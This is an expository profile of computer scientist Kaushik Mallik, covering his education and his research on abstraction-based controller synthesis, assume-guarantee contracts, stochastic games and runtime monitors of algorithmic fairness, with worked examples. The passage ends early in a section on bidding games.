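# Kaushik Mallik: his career and research in controller synthesis, fairness monitoring and shielding

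## Education in control engineering and the method he took up

Kaushik Mallik is a computer scientist who designs software with mathematical guarantees. Most of his work concerns programs that steer machines such as cars and robots, and some of the newer work concerns programs that make decisions about people. He comes from Kolkata in India and works at the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid. On his homepage, *Kaushik Mallik*, he gives his main objective as design principles for making AI safe and trustworthy. His career in outline:

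- 2008 to 2015: degrees in electrical engineering and in control, both in India, with a stay in Berlin for the master's thesis.
- 2016 to 2022: doctorate in computer science at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, under Rupak Majumdar.
- 2022 to 2024: postdoctoral researcher with Thomas Henzinger at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), where he worked on programs that watch automated decisions for bias.
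- Since 2024: assistant research professor at IMDEA Software. In November 2025 IMDEA Software (2025) announced that he had won a five-year Ramón y Cajal fellowship, a Spanish government grant with which he can build his own group.

### Kolkata, Roorkee, Berlin

Mallik started in electrical engineering, receiving a B.Tech from the Meghnad Saha Institute of Technology in Kolkata in 2012. He then moved towards control, the branch of engineering that steers a process by measuring and correcting it. In 2015 he received an M.Tech in systems and control from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Roorkee, where he finished first in his department. The publication list in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) includes one paper from electrical engineering, on designing an induction motor with a genetic algorithm. Almost all the others concern controllers, games on graphs or fairness.

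Mallik did the research for his master's thesis at the Technical University of Berlin from September 2014 to March 2015, on a scholarship from the German academic exchange service. Jörg Raisch and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck supervised him. He studied discrete event systems, which change state only when an event occurs, such as a part arriving on a factory line or a machine stopping. A controller for such a system, called a supervisor, watches the events and blocks some of them so that only acceptable sequences can occur.

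An automaton with more memory can describe more complicated requirements for acceptable behaviour. A finite automaton cannot count without limit, so it cannot express the requirement that as many parts leave a store as have entered it. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has a stack. In *Extending Supervisory Controller Synthesis to Deterministic Pushdown Automata*, Schmuck, Schneider and colleagues took a step towards supervisors for such requirements, with an algorithm that removes as little behaviour as possible. Mallik's thesis dealt with requirements of the same kind for systems made of several parts, and he and Schmuck returned to the subject in a conference paper, *Supervisory controller synthesis for decomposable deterministic context free specification languages* (2016). The thesis title refers to "maximally permissive" control, meaning that the supervisor blocks only what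 it must. The same idea appears years later in his work on shields, which are programs that override unsafe decisions.

He was an intern at MPI-SWS under Majumdar and Schmuck from October to December 2015, and he joined as a doctoral student the next year. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Pushing the Barriers in Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), he writes that he would most likely not have ended up at MPI-SWS if he had not met Schmuck.

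### Cyber-physical systems and specifications

The systems in the Berlin thesis changed state in discrete steps. At MPI-SWS, Mallik turned to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or interacts with something that obeys physical laws. In IMDEA Software's 2024 interview *Kaushik Mallik*, he gives robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars and power-system controllers as examples.

Engineers describe the physical part by its state, the numbers that matter at a given moment, and by inputs that influence how the state changes. For a car, the state includes position and velocity, and the inputs are throttle and steering angle. A controller selects an input based on the current state. Engineers represent the effects of wind, a rough road or an inexact model as a disturbance, a term that nobody chooses and for which the designer knows only the bounds.

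A specification states precisely what the system must do or avoid. Researchers in this field often write them in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, "always stay inside the set G" is a safety specification, and "avoid the obstacles until you reach the target" is a reach-avoid specification.

Traditional design either tunes a few parameters by trial and error or optimises a cost function. Mallik objects that such methods offer little support for nonlinear, disturbed systems with logical requirements, and that on large systems they become infeasible or give up the strong guarantee. Engineers can also build the controller first and verify it afterwards. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) point out in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* that if the check fails, the engineer has to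 find the fault, repair the design and check again. Controller synthesis combines design and verification. An algorithm takes the system model and the specification and computes a controller that is correct by construction.

### Abstraction-based control

Könighofer (2023) asked Mallik in *On Correct CPS Systems* for a paper that had heavily influenced his work. Mallik named the one by Reissig and his co-authors, which he cited as a 2016 publication, and spoke of a "lasting influence" and a "clean solution". Mascot-SDS, then the latest tool from Mallik's line of work, still used components of SCOTS, a tool built on the paper's method.

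Computer scientists already had algorithms that turn a temporal-logic formula into a controller for a system with finitely many states. But a car's position is a real number, and no algorithm can go through all real numbers. Abstraction-based control therefore replaces the continuous system with a finite model, solves a game on that model and translates the solution back to the original system.

To build the finite model, the method divides the region of interest into a grid of equal-sized boxes, called cells, and treats each cell as a single state. It also fixes a sampling time and selects a finite number of inputs, then computes where each input leads from each cell. In the version that Mallik uses, the computer simulates the undisturbed system from the centre of the cell for one sampling period. Around the end point it draws a box large enough to contain the end points from every other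 start in the cell under every admissible disturbance. Each cell that this box touches counts as a possible successor. The model therefore over-approximates the dynamics, meaning that it contains every move the real system can make from one sample to the next, and usually some that it cannot.

The method maps the specification onto the same grid conservatively. Any cell that touches an obstacle counts as an obstacle, and a cell counts as part of the target only if it lies entirely inside the target.

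The problem is now a two-player game between the controller and the environment. In each cell, the controller picks an input, and then the environment picks any one of the successor cells for that input. The controller wins if the sequence of cells satisfies the specification however the environment plays. The environment has more power in this game than in the real system, because its choice determines both the disturbance and the system's position within the current cell.

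For safety specifications, a short loop solves the game. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) use this standard procedure in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. The loop starts with the set S of all safe cells and removes from S every cell in which no input keeps all successors inside S. Each removal may leave other cells without a good input, so the loop repeats until nothing changes, which must happen because there are finitely many cells. In each remaining cell, the controller allows exactly those inputs whose successors all lie in S.

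To run the result on the real system, one looks up the cell that contains the current state and applies an input that the winning strategy allows there. Reissig and colleagues worked out when so crude a lookup is enough. Write Q for the map from a real state to its cell, F₁ for the real dynamics and F₂ for the finite model. Q is a feedback refinement relation if two conditions hold for every state x:

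- every input that the model allows in the cell Q(x) is also available to the real system at x;
- for every such input u, Q(F₁(x, u)) ⊆ F₂(Q(x), u). In words, wherever u can take the real system, the model lists the corresponding cell as a successor.

Each real run under the controller produces a sequence of cells that, by the second condition, is a legal play of the game. The controller wins every play, so the sequence satisfies the specification on the grid. Because of the cautious rounding, the real run then satisfies the original specification. This guarantee holds for any specification on sequences of states and inputs, including some that the most common temporal logic cannot express, such as a condition that must hold at every even time step.

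Older relations between system and model impose weaker conditions, but the resulting controllers are harder to implement. Under an alternating simulation relation, a common choice, the real system needs only *some* input to match each input in the model, and the right one may depend on the exact position within the cell. The controller then needs the exact state, but real sensors give rounded and noisy values. It may also have to contain the whole finite model, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions. A feedback refinement relation removes both requirements. Reissig and colleagues also proved that such a relation is necessary if every controller that works on the model is to work on the real system through the lookup alone.

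Feedback refinement relations are simpler, but their guarantee is weaker. Mallik notes that the field's original techniques relied on bisimulation relations and that, where these exist, the algorithm finds a controller on the model if and only if the real system has one. Feedback refinement relations cover a very broad class of nonlinear systems, without the stability assumptions that many other approaches need. They guarantee that a controller found on the model can be used to control the real system, but the algorithm may fail to find one even when one exists.

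### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single number in its state is enough to see the missing half. Let x be the water level in a tank, and let the next level be

x' = x + u + w.

The pump setting u is −1, 0 or 1, and the disturbance w, perhaps rain or a leak, lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The specification is that x must stay in [1, 3] forever.

A controller for this exists. It pumps water in when the level is below 1.5, pumps it out when the level is above 2.5, and does nothing in between. From any starting level in [1, 3], it keeps the level between 1.3 and 2.7 from the first step on.

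With cells of width 1, the safe set consists of two cells, [1, 2] and [2, 3]. From [1, 2] with u = 0, the next level can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2, so the model has a transition to the unsafe cell below 1, and the environment will take it. With u = 1 the range is 1.8 to 3.2, which extends above 3, and with u = −1 it is −0.2 to 1.2, which extends below 1. By symmetry, every input also fails for [2, 3]. The loop therefore removes both cells in its first round, and the method returns no controller.

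Some of the moves that cause the failure could never happen. With the pump off, a level of 1.5 cannot fall below 1.3, but a level of 1.0 can fall to 0.8. The model records only that the level is somewhere in [1, 2], and no single input works for every level in that cell.

Cells of width 0.5 give a different result. In the lowest cell with u = 1, the centre 1.25 moves to 2.25. Half a cell width (0.25) and the disturbance (0.2) widen this to the range from 1.8 to 2.7. The same calculation for the other cells gives:

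| Cell | Input u | Range of the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| 2.5 to 3 | −1 | 1.3 to 2.2 |

Every range stays inside [1, 3], so the loop removes nothing and the controller covers the whole safe set. The controller needs only the current cell to choose each action. Suppose the level starts at 1.2, in the lowest cell, and the disturbance is always at its worst. The controller pumps in, and the level rises to 2.4. The controller then leaves the pump off, and the level drifts up to 2.6. Next it pumps out, the level falls to 1.4, and the controller pumps in again.

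The method is sound, meaning that every controller it returns is correct if its assumptions hold. It is not complete, because it can miss a controller that exists, as it did with cells of width 1. An empty result therefore shows only that this grid did not work.

Incompleteness also has a milder form, in which the method finds a controller that is stricter than necessary. At a level of 1.3 it would be safe to leave the pump off, because the next level would lie between 1.1 and 1.5. The controller in the table forbids this because of the lower levels in the same cell. With cells of width 0.25, inputs 0 and 1 would both be allowed between 1.25 and 1.5. Corsi and colleagues regard some incompleteness as unavoidable in a sound method, because the control of nonlinear systems against temporal-logic specifications is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

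The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If a leak could lower the level by 0.6 in one step, a tank at 1.5 with the pump off could drop to 0.9, and the proof would no longer hold. Mallik says in the IMDEA Software interview that correctness relies on the validity of the assumed model. For a continuous-time system, the basic guarantee also covers only the sampling instants, though Reissig and colleagues describe how a tightened specification can extend it to the time in between.

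If a coarse grid fails, the obvious remedy is a finer one. In the tank example this took little extra computation, because halving the cell width only turned two cells into four. In two dimensions, halving the width splits each square into four, and in n dimensions it multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ. A grid with four cells along each axis has 4 cells for the tank, 64 for a vehicle with three state variables and 4,096 for a system with six. Halving the width increases these numbers to 8, 512 and 262,144. Dionysos' *Abstraction-based control*, from a project that develops solvers of this type, calls this problem by its usual name, the curse of dimensionality. Mallik's doctoral research started from the trade-off between cells so large that the controller may have no winning strategy and cells so small that the computation may never finish.

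## Doctoral research at MPI-SWS, 2016 to 2022

Mallik defended his thesis at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern on 24 June 2022. It deals with the computational demands of fine grids, the design of separate controllers for interacting components, and systems with random disturbances. He graduated summa cum laude, and in 2023 the thesis won the Doctoral Dissertation Award of ETAPS, a group of European conferences on the theory and practice of software.

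Rupak Majumdar, Mallik's adviser, and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck were both his co-authors. Schmuck mentored him closely from the beginning, and Mallik writes that he spent more hours brainstorming with her than with anyone else. Sadegh Soudjani worked with him and Majumdar on stochastic systems and on building finite models component by component. Soudjani, Majumdar and Necmiye Ozay reviewed the thesis. Mallik told Könighofer that early in his doctorate he would rather spend days stuck on a problem than discuss it with colleagues, and that he wished he had understood the value of collaboration sooner.

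### Coarse cells where possible, fine cells where needed

If a uniform grid needs small cells in one place, it must have them everywhere. But large cells are enough to steer a vehicle through open space, and small ones are needed only in narrow passages or at the edges of obstacles. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses several grids, called layers, over the same region. The cell width and the sampling time double from each layer to the next coarser one. Kyle Hsu, the first author, was one of the students Mallik mentored.

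Cámara, Girard and Gössler had already used several layers in 2011, for systems without disturbances. But building every layer in advance still means building the finest one in full, which takes most of the computation. A lazy algorithm computes a cell's transitions only when the search needs them. Mallik and his co-authors took this idea from software verification.

For safety specifications, Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, proceed in rounds. With three layers, a round goes as follows:

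1. In the coarsest layer, compute all transitions. Keep each cell in which some input avoids the unsafe states for one step.
2. Mark the remaining cells as potentially losing. A method with a single grid would discard them here.
3. In the middle layer, compute transitions only for the area that these cells cover, and keep the smaller cells that have a good input.
4. Do the same in the finest layer for whatever is left. Cells that fail there too are lost for good and join the unsafe set.

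The next round starts in the coarsest layer with the larger unsafe set, and the algorithm stops when the safe region no longer changes. Each round takes only one step per layer so that a coarse cell can also rely on fine cells next to it. If the loop ran to the end in the coarsest layer, a coarse cell could stay in the safe region only if it and other coarse cells formed a safe set by themselves.

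In the water tank from the previous section, both cells of width 1 would fail immediately, so the algorithm would have to compute the narrow cells everywhere and would gain nothing. The algorithm helps when most of the region is far from danger. On a voltage converter benchmark, cells from the two coarsest of six layers covered most of the safe set.

Reach-avoid specifications need a different order, because the winning region grows outwards from the target. The algorithm first extends the region as far as it can with the largest cells. When they can't extend it further, for instance at a gap between two obstacles, the algorithm moves to a finer layer and computes transitions only for cells that might reach the winning region within a few steps. After those steps it tries the coarser layer again, which may work once the region extends through the gap.

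This switching loses no solutions. The combined controller works from every state that the finest grid alone would have covered.

Mallik implemented the method in a tool called Mascot and tested it on a vehicle with three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. The vehicle had to reach a target among obstacles while a disturbance pushed it off course. He compared Mascot with SCOTS, which used only the finest grid, and with a non-lazy version that built all three layers first. The times are in seconds:

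| Step | Finest grid only | Three layers, non-lazy | Three layers, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the finite model | 2,590 | 2,628 | 588 |
| Solving the game | 818 | 73 | 21 |
| Total | 3,408 | 2,701 | 609 |

Using layers made the game much easier to solve, but building the models still took about 44 minutes. Lazy computation reduced that to less than ten. The advantage depends on how much open space there is. When Mallik placed 20 obstacles in the area, the algorithm computed fine cells everywhere, and the extra bookkeeping made it slightly slower than the non-lazy version. This part of the thesis covers only safety and reach-avoid specifications.

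### Contracts between components

Layers reduce the number of cells, but the algorithm still treats the system as a whole. If a system consists of components, one can instead try to design a controller for each. This is difficult because each component's success may depend on what the others do.

Mallik explains this with two senders that share a data bus. Each must send one packet within four time steps. If both transmit in the same step, the bus rejects both packets. Each controller sees only its own state and whether the other sender was busy or idle.

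If the designer assumes the worst of the other sender, no controller exists, because that sender could block the bus all the time. Assuming that the other sender will meet its own specification does not help either. The specification requires only that its packet get through eventually, so the two senders could still collide or wait for each other until time runs out.

An assume-guarantee contract is more specific. For each component, it contains an assumption about the other component's visible behaviour and a guarantee about its own. Two contracts are compatible if each component's guarantee implies the other's assumption and each component has a controller that can fulfil its contract.

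Each guarantee depends on the other, but the definition avoids circularity by allowing a component to break its guarantee only after the other side has broken the assumption. Both guarantees hold at the start. If both have held up to step k, so have both assumptions, and both guarantees must also hold at step k + 1, so by induction they hold at every step.

The algorithm searches for compatible contracts by negotiation. In the bus example, it starts without assumptions and finds that neither sender can be sure of meeting its deadline, although each could with the other's help. It then computes an assumption that would be enough for sender 0, namely that sender 1 is silent after the second cycle. This assumption becomes sender 1's guarantee.

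Sender 1 now has to deliver its packet by the second cycle, which it cannot ensure if sender 0 may transmit at any time. So the algorithm computes an assumption for sender 1, that sender 0 is silent in the second cycle, and makes it sender 0's guarantee. This completes the first round, and both checks succeed in the second. Sender 1 transmits in the second cycle and sender 0 transmits later.

Ideally, each assumption would restrict the other component as little as possible, but there may be no single least restrictive assumption. Suppose a component must call heads or tails before the other component shows its coin, and fails if the call is wrong. It succeeds if it can assume a particular infinite sequence of heads and tails. Any sequence will do, and none of these assumptions is weaker than another. Mallik's algorithm therefore computes assumptions that may be stricter than necessary. It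 builds on a 2008 method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann that forbids particular moves in particular states.

The tool for this part is called Agnes. In a larger version of the bus problem, with 255 states in one sender and 67 in the other, Agnes found contracts in 19 seconds. A shortcut that looks for stricter but simpler assumptions reduced this to 0.3 seconds. In a second example, one component puts objects into a queue and the other takes them out and processes them. Agnes found contracts in only five of eight test cases, although each component had at most 16 states.

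Some failures are unavoidable. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that the general problem is undecidable, so a sound method has to be incomplete. Others come from Mallik's own restrictions. Agnes handles only two components, and its contracts can contain only safety properties. For example, a contract can require silence in the second cycle, but it cannot require a component to give way again and again without specifying when. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) removes the restriction to safety for two players on a shared game graph. Its method is both sound and complete, so it finds contracts whenever the players could reach both goals by cooperating.

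### Random disturbances

So far, the environment could choose any disturbance within the bounds, including the worst one at every step. Real noise is often random, which makes this assumption too pessimistic. Suppose an input takes a robot from its current cell to the target with probability at least 0.1 and otherwise leaves it where it is. An adversary could keep the robot there forever. With random noise, the probability that it is still there after n steps is at most 0.9ⁿ. This bound is about half a percent after 50 steps and tends to zero, so the robot reaches the target with probability one.

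The third part of the thesis uses this effect for nonlinear systems and omega-regular specifications, which describe infinite behaviour such as visiting a region again and again. Mallik first looks for the states from which a controller can meet the specification with probability one. From any other state, the controller tries to reach one of these states, and the probability of reaching one is a lower bound on the probability of meeting the specification. Methods for this second step already existed, so he concentrated on the first.

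The grid now needs two sets of successors for each cell c and input u:

- The over-approximation contains every cell that the system can reach with positive probability from at least one point in c.
- The under-approximation contains only cells c′ for which there is some ε > 0 such that P(next state in c′ | x, u) ≥ ε for every point x in c.

The same ε has to work for the whole cell. Otherwise the system could drift towards points from which escape becomes less and less likely, and it might never leave.

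Mallik uses these sets to build a game with two players and chance, called a 2.5-player game because chance counts as half a player. The controller picks an input. The opponent, which represents the unknown position within the cell, then picks a set of possible next cells. This set must include the whole under-approximation and may include one more cell from the over-approximation. Chance then selects a cell from the set. If the under-approximation is {C2, C3} and the over-approximation is {C1, C2, C3, C4}, the opponent can choose {C2, C3}, {C1, C2, C3} or {C2, C3, C4}, so C2 and C3 always remain possible.

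If the controller wins this game with probability one from some cell, the real system can meet the specification with probability one from every point in that cell. The winning cells therefore lie inside the region Mallik is looking for. He bounds the region from outside by solving the game again with the controller also making the opponent's choices. The true region lies between the two results, and the cells in the gap remain undecided with this grid.

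To solve such games, Mallik replaced chance with a fairness rule under which a play that returns to a random position infinitely often takes each possible move from it infinitely often. The standard algorithm for reaching a target set X repeatedly adds to X the positions from which the controller can force the next move into X. The new algorithm also adds an environment position if one of its fair moves leads into X and all its moves stay inside a larger set Y. The play may circle in Y for a while, but eventually the fair move takes it into X. An outer loop shrinks Y until every position in it can reach the target in this way. Similar substitutions in known algorithms cover all omega-regular specifications.

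The rule is also useful outside control. Mallik implemented it in a tool, Fairsyn, and used it to prevent deadlock in a network protocol where several threads share two queues. Fairness here means that the scheduler eventually runs every thread. The tool solved a game with 87 million positions in under four minutes. MPI-SWS lists a 2022 conference paper from this line of work as a best-paper nominee.

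Mascot-SDS combines the grid and the game solver. In one experiment, a vehicle had to visit an office and a kitchen repeatedly without hitting the door between them when it was closed. The specification assumed that the door would keep opening and would then stay open until the vehicle reached the kitchen. Mallik got no controller on any of the three grids he tried when he treated the noise as an adversary, but Mascot-SDS found one on all three when he treated it as random. Finer cells narrowed the gap between the two bounds, but computing the inner bound took nine hours on the finest grid, compared with 31 minutes on the coarsest.

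He also compared Mascot-SDS with StochasticSynthesis, a tool by Dutreix, Huh and Coogan, on a system with two state variables. The specification required that whenever the system entered a certain region, it stay there for at least two more steps. On a grid with cells of width 1/8, Mascot-SDS built the model in 0.2 seconds and computed both bounds in 0.7 seconds. StochasticSynthesis took 35 minutes and 9 minutes for the same steps, though its bounds were somewhat closer together. With cells half as wide, StochasticSynthesis ran out of memory, while Mascot-SDS finished in about six seconds. Much of the difference arises because Mascot-SDS stores the game using compact diagrams that represent large sets of cells, while StochasticSynthesis lists the cells one by one.

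This comparison favoured Mascot-SDS because Mallik had switched off the other tool's selective grid refinement. With that feature on, Mascot-SDS was still much faster on this specification for the same precision, but the two tools were closer on a second specification.

### Dependence on the model

All these guarantees depend on the assumed model. Mascot needs a correct bound on the disturbance, and Agnes needs correct finite models of both components. Mascot-SDS needs the range of the noise but not the exact probabilities, and the noise must be independent from one step to the next. Gusts that last several steps would violate this independence, and the argument from repeated chances might no longer hold.

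Very cautious bounds often lead to a controller too restrictive to be of practical use, according to MPI-SWS, and Mallik notes that there may be no controller at all. In 2019, he worked with Yunjun Bai and others to develop a method that updates the finite model locally when the disturbance changes during operation. The method still needs a worst-case bound that holds everywhere.

In 2019, during an internship with Claire Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, Mallik worked on abstraction-based control for black-box systems, which have no usable model. He lists the problem as open in his thesis, because the data-driven methods available in 2022 made strong assumptions about the system, could not handle disturbances or supported only a few kinds of specification. With other co-authors, Schmuck and Soudjani published methods in 2025 and 2026 that build the finite model from data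 when the dynamics are unknown.

Mallik estimated in 2022 that the best tools could still handle only about ten state variables, while realistic models of cyber-physical systems have tens to hundreds.

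## Postdoctoral research at ISTA, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Mallik joined Thomas Henzinger's group at ISTA in Klosterneuburg, Austria. The controllers in his thesis depended on a model of the system they steered, but such a model is rarely available for a bank's lending software. An outsider can record who applied and who got a loan, but can't see how the software decides. At ISTA, Mallik therefore worked on runtime monitors, programs that observe a running system and report how far it satisfies a property, without changing its behaviour. An independent body could run a monitor, because the monitor needs no access to the software's internals.

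His main co-authors besides Henzinger were Konstantin Kueffner, a doctoral student he mentored, and Mahyar Karimi, whom he also lists as a mentee. They built on a 2019 monitor by Aws Albarghouthi and Samuel Vinitsky for repeated, separate decisions about people from a fixed population. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) combines and extends two of the group's 2023 papers.

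### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Suppose a bank's applicants belong to group A or group B. Demographic parity compares the acceptance rates of the two groups:

P(loan | A) − P(loan | B).

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among qualified applicants only, here those who would repay. For both measures, zero means equal treatment.

The two measures, equal opportunity and demographic parity, can give different results. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, and the bank lends to exactly those people, the difference in equal opportunity is zero, but the difference in demographic parity is 0.20. The monitors work with either measure, and Henzinger and colleagues leave the choice between them to the wider literature on fairness.

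### An estimate after every decision

A program can monitor demographic parity with little more than four counters, which track the applicants and the accepted applicants in each group. After each decision, it updates the counters, recomputes the gap between the groups' acceptance rates and outputs an interval around it. The interval is necessary because a short run of decisions can look biased by chance.

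Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin of error. If n independent applicants from one group all have the same chance of acceptance, the observed rate lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence in the gap, one can allow each of the two rates an error probability of 0.025 and add the margins.

Suppose the bank has accepted 55% of 400 applicants from group A and 45% of 400 from group B. Each rate has a margin of about 0.074, so the gap is 0.10 ± 0.15, and the true gap could be zero or favour group B. With 4,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the gap's margin falls to about 0.05 and the interval excludes zero. Having ten times as many applicants reduces the margin by a factor of about three, the square root of ten.

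These margins are conservative. With 400 applicants per group, the usual normal approximation would give a margin of about 0.07, small enough for the interval to exclude zero. But that approximation becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. Henzinger and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold for every sample size, which Hoeffding's inequality provides.

Adding separate margins makes the total margin wider than necessary, and the excess grows with the number of probabilities in the measure. Mallik and his co-authors therefore estimate the measure as a whole where they can. For demographic parity, their monitor pairs the first applicant from group A with the first from group B, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair contributes 1, 0 or −1, and the average of these numbers estimates the gap. In the example, this reduces the margin from 0.148 to 0.136.

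If many more applicants come from one group, the list of unmatched outcomes could grow without limit. The monitor avoids this by storing only the number of each outcome and drawing the outcomes in random order when it needs them. The order doesn't matter, because every applicant in the group has the same chance of acceptance.

The method also works when one event influences the next, as long as the events form a Markov chain, where the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state. Each time the chain returns to the state "applicant from group A", the chance of acceptance is the same, whatever happened before. The outcomes of these visits are therefore independent, so the inequality applies.

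In simulations on a 2017 laptop, an update took 13 microseconds on average for demographic parity and 22 for equal opportunity. It took 54 microseconds for a third measure, which estimated how much qualified students spend, for instance on private tuition, to reach the cutoff grade for college admission.

### When someone keeps watching

The 95% in the example refers to a single moment. Henzinger and colleagues call a monitor pointwise sound if, at each moment, its interval contains the true value with at least the stated probability. They call it uniformly sound if, with at least that probability, all its intervals contain the true value, including future ones.

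The difference matters to a regulator who opens an investigation the first time an interval excludes zero. At any fixed moment, the interval for a perfectly fair bank has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but the monitor produces a new interval after every decision. If it uses Hoeffding margins and runs forever, some interval will miss the true value with probability one. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, draw the same distinction for programs that intervene in decisions.

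Uniform soundness requires wider intervals. By the formula in the 2025 paper, the margin grows from about 0.14 to about 0.30 for 400 pairs, and from about 0.04 to just under 0.10 for 4,000 pairs. The monitor then needs about 3,700 pairs instead of about 740 to detect the bias in the example. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky had obtained uniform guarantees by dividing the permitted error probability among all moments in time, which makes the intervals wider still. The newer monitors use a result by Steven Howard and others that divides this probability among increasingly long stretches of time, so there are far fewer shares.

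### Hidden information

The monitor described so far receives the full state of the system. A third party might learn an applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the credit score. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extended the method to this case. When states are hidden, the visible events need not form a Markov chain, because earlier events may carry information about the current hidden state. The outcomes are then no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

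The paper uses two coins to illustrate a further difficulty. One lands on heads with probability 0.9, the other on tails with probability 0.9, and the observer cannot tell which coin is in use. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, heads and tails balance out in the long run. But if someone picks a coin at random once and keeps it, every long run is heavily biased, even though the average over both possible runs is fair. A monitor has only one run, so it cannot estimate that average.

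To exclude such cases, the monitor needs additional assumptions:

- The system keeps returning to all its states, and not in a fixed cycle.
- It starts in its stationary distribution, in which the probability of each state stays the same from step to step. A system that has run for a long time is usually close to this.
- The designer knows an upper bound on the mixing time, which measures how long the system takes to forget where it started.

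The margin grows with the square root of the bound on the mixing time, so the result is less useful when the bound is large. In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, the available bound was about 170,000 steps. After 700 million observations, the estimate had nearly settled, but the guaranteed interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1.

Henzinger and colleagues calculated that a simplified measure would need about four billion observations to reach a margin of 0.1, which would take eleven years at a million observations a day. The measure compares the share of events in which an applicant from group A gets a loan with the share in which an applicant from group B does. Demographic parity would need about a trillion observations, because it divides one uncertain number by another.

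Much of this comes from the pessimistic bound. In a small artificial system, the true mixing time was about 7 steps, but a general-purpose bound gave 205. Using the true value made the intervals about five times narrower. For large systems with hidden states, the monitor is sound but impractical without a much better bound.

### Decisions that change the population

All these monitors assume that the probabilities stay fixed, but lending can change them. If a bank applies equal opportunity to a group with many risky borrowers, it may grant loans that people cannot repay. Each default lowers a credit score, and the group ends up worse off than before. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, a paper for the fairness conference FAccT, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) presented a monitor for this situation. It estimates the current gap between the two groups' average credit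 scores.

Averaging all past scores would not work, because the old ones describe a population that no longer exists. The monitor therefore uses a change function, Δ, which gives the shift in a group's average after each event. In a group of N people, a repaid loan raises one person's score by 1 and the average by 1/N. A default lowers the average by 1/N, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. (Scores at the top or bottom of the scale cannot move further.)

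Write x₁, x₂, … for the observed scores in one group and Dₛ for the total shift before observation s. The monitor proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract Dₛ from each xₛ, which removes the drift.
2. Average the results to estimate the group's initial mean.
3. Add the total shift so far, Dₜ, to estimate the current mean.

The paper introduces the idea with a coin whose chance of heads changes after every toss. Suppose it rises by 0.02 after heads and falls by 0.02 after tails, and the first four tosses are heads, heads, heads, tails. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and subtract from each result the change in the chance since the first toss. This gives 1, 0.98, 0.96 and −0.06, which average to 0.72, the estimate for the first toss. The chance has risen by 0.06 by the fourth toss, so the estimate for that toss is 0.78. Four tosses are far too few for a good estimate, but the steps are the same for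 any number.

The margin of error requires a different argument because each observation now depends on earlier ones. For example, whether one person defaults affects the score the bank is likely to see next. But the difference between an observation and its expected value, given all earlier observations, still averages zero. After the correction for drift, the error in the estimated initial mean is the average of these differences. Their running total is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given its history, equals its present value.

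Azuma's inequality and its relatives bound martingales much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds sums of independent observations. For credit scores between 0 and c, the margin after t observations in a group is

c · √(2 ln(2/δ) / t).

This is twice the Hoeffding margin for a fixed population, and it shrinks at the same rate. The guarantee is pointwise.

Mallik and his co-authors tested the monitor on data from ml-fairness-gym, an existing simulator. One bank maximised its own reward, and another also applied equal opportunity to each round of loans. In the long run, the reward-maximising bank produced the fairer distribution of credit scores, as Alexander D'Amour and others had already found in simulations in 2020. Mallik and his co-authors newly showed that a monitor could track the gap as it developed, without information about either bank's policy or who would repay. Each update took about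 3 microseconds.

A second experiment concerned attention allocation, in which an allocator divides a limited number of inspections among several locations where incidents occur. In this model, incidents later increase at neglected locations and decrease at inspected ones. The monitor estimated the difference between two locations in the probability that an incident is discovered. Its estimate stayed close to the true difference for three allocators: one that ignored incident rates, one that tried to miss as few incidents as possible, and one that did the same under a fairness constraint. An update took 28 microseconds. However, the monitor received the full number of incidents at each location, including those the allocator had missed, which a real inspectorate would seldom know.

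The change function is also a strong requirement. The monitor must have the correct effect of each repayment or default on the group's average, though it does not need to predict whether people will repay. If a default lowered the average twice as much as Δ assumes, the error would build up with every default, and the interval would not reflect it. Henzinger and colleagues list three open problems: weakening the requirements on Δ, handling noisy or partial observations, and monitoring people with several relevant features. They also propose combining monitoring with intervention, which the group later did with fairness shields.

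### Bidding for the next action

Mallik's second project at ISTA concerned bidding games, two-player games on a graph in which the players bid at each step for the right to move. In the version he used most, the players' budgets add up to 1. Both bid at the same time, and the higher bidder pays the bid to the other player and moves a token along an edge. *Infinite-Duration Bidding Games* (2017) traces the idea to Richman games, named after David Richman, and recalls their central result, that every position has a threshold budget. A player can force a win with more than this amount but not with less.

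If a single auction decides the game, the threshold is 1/2, because a player with more than half the money can always outbid the other. If a player needs to win only one of two auctions, the threshold is 1/4. The player bids 1/4 in the first auction, so the opponent must pay at least that much to win it, which leaves the player with more than half the money for the second.

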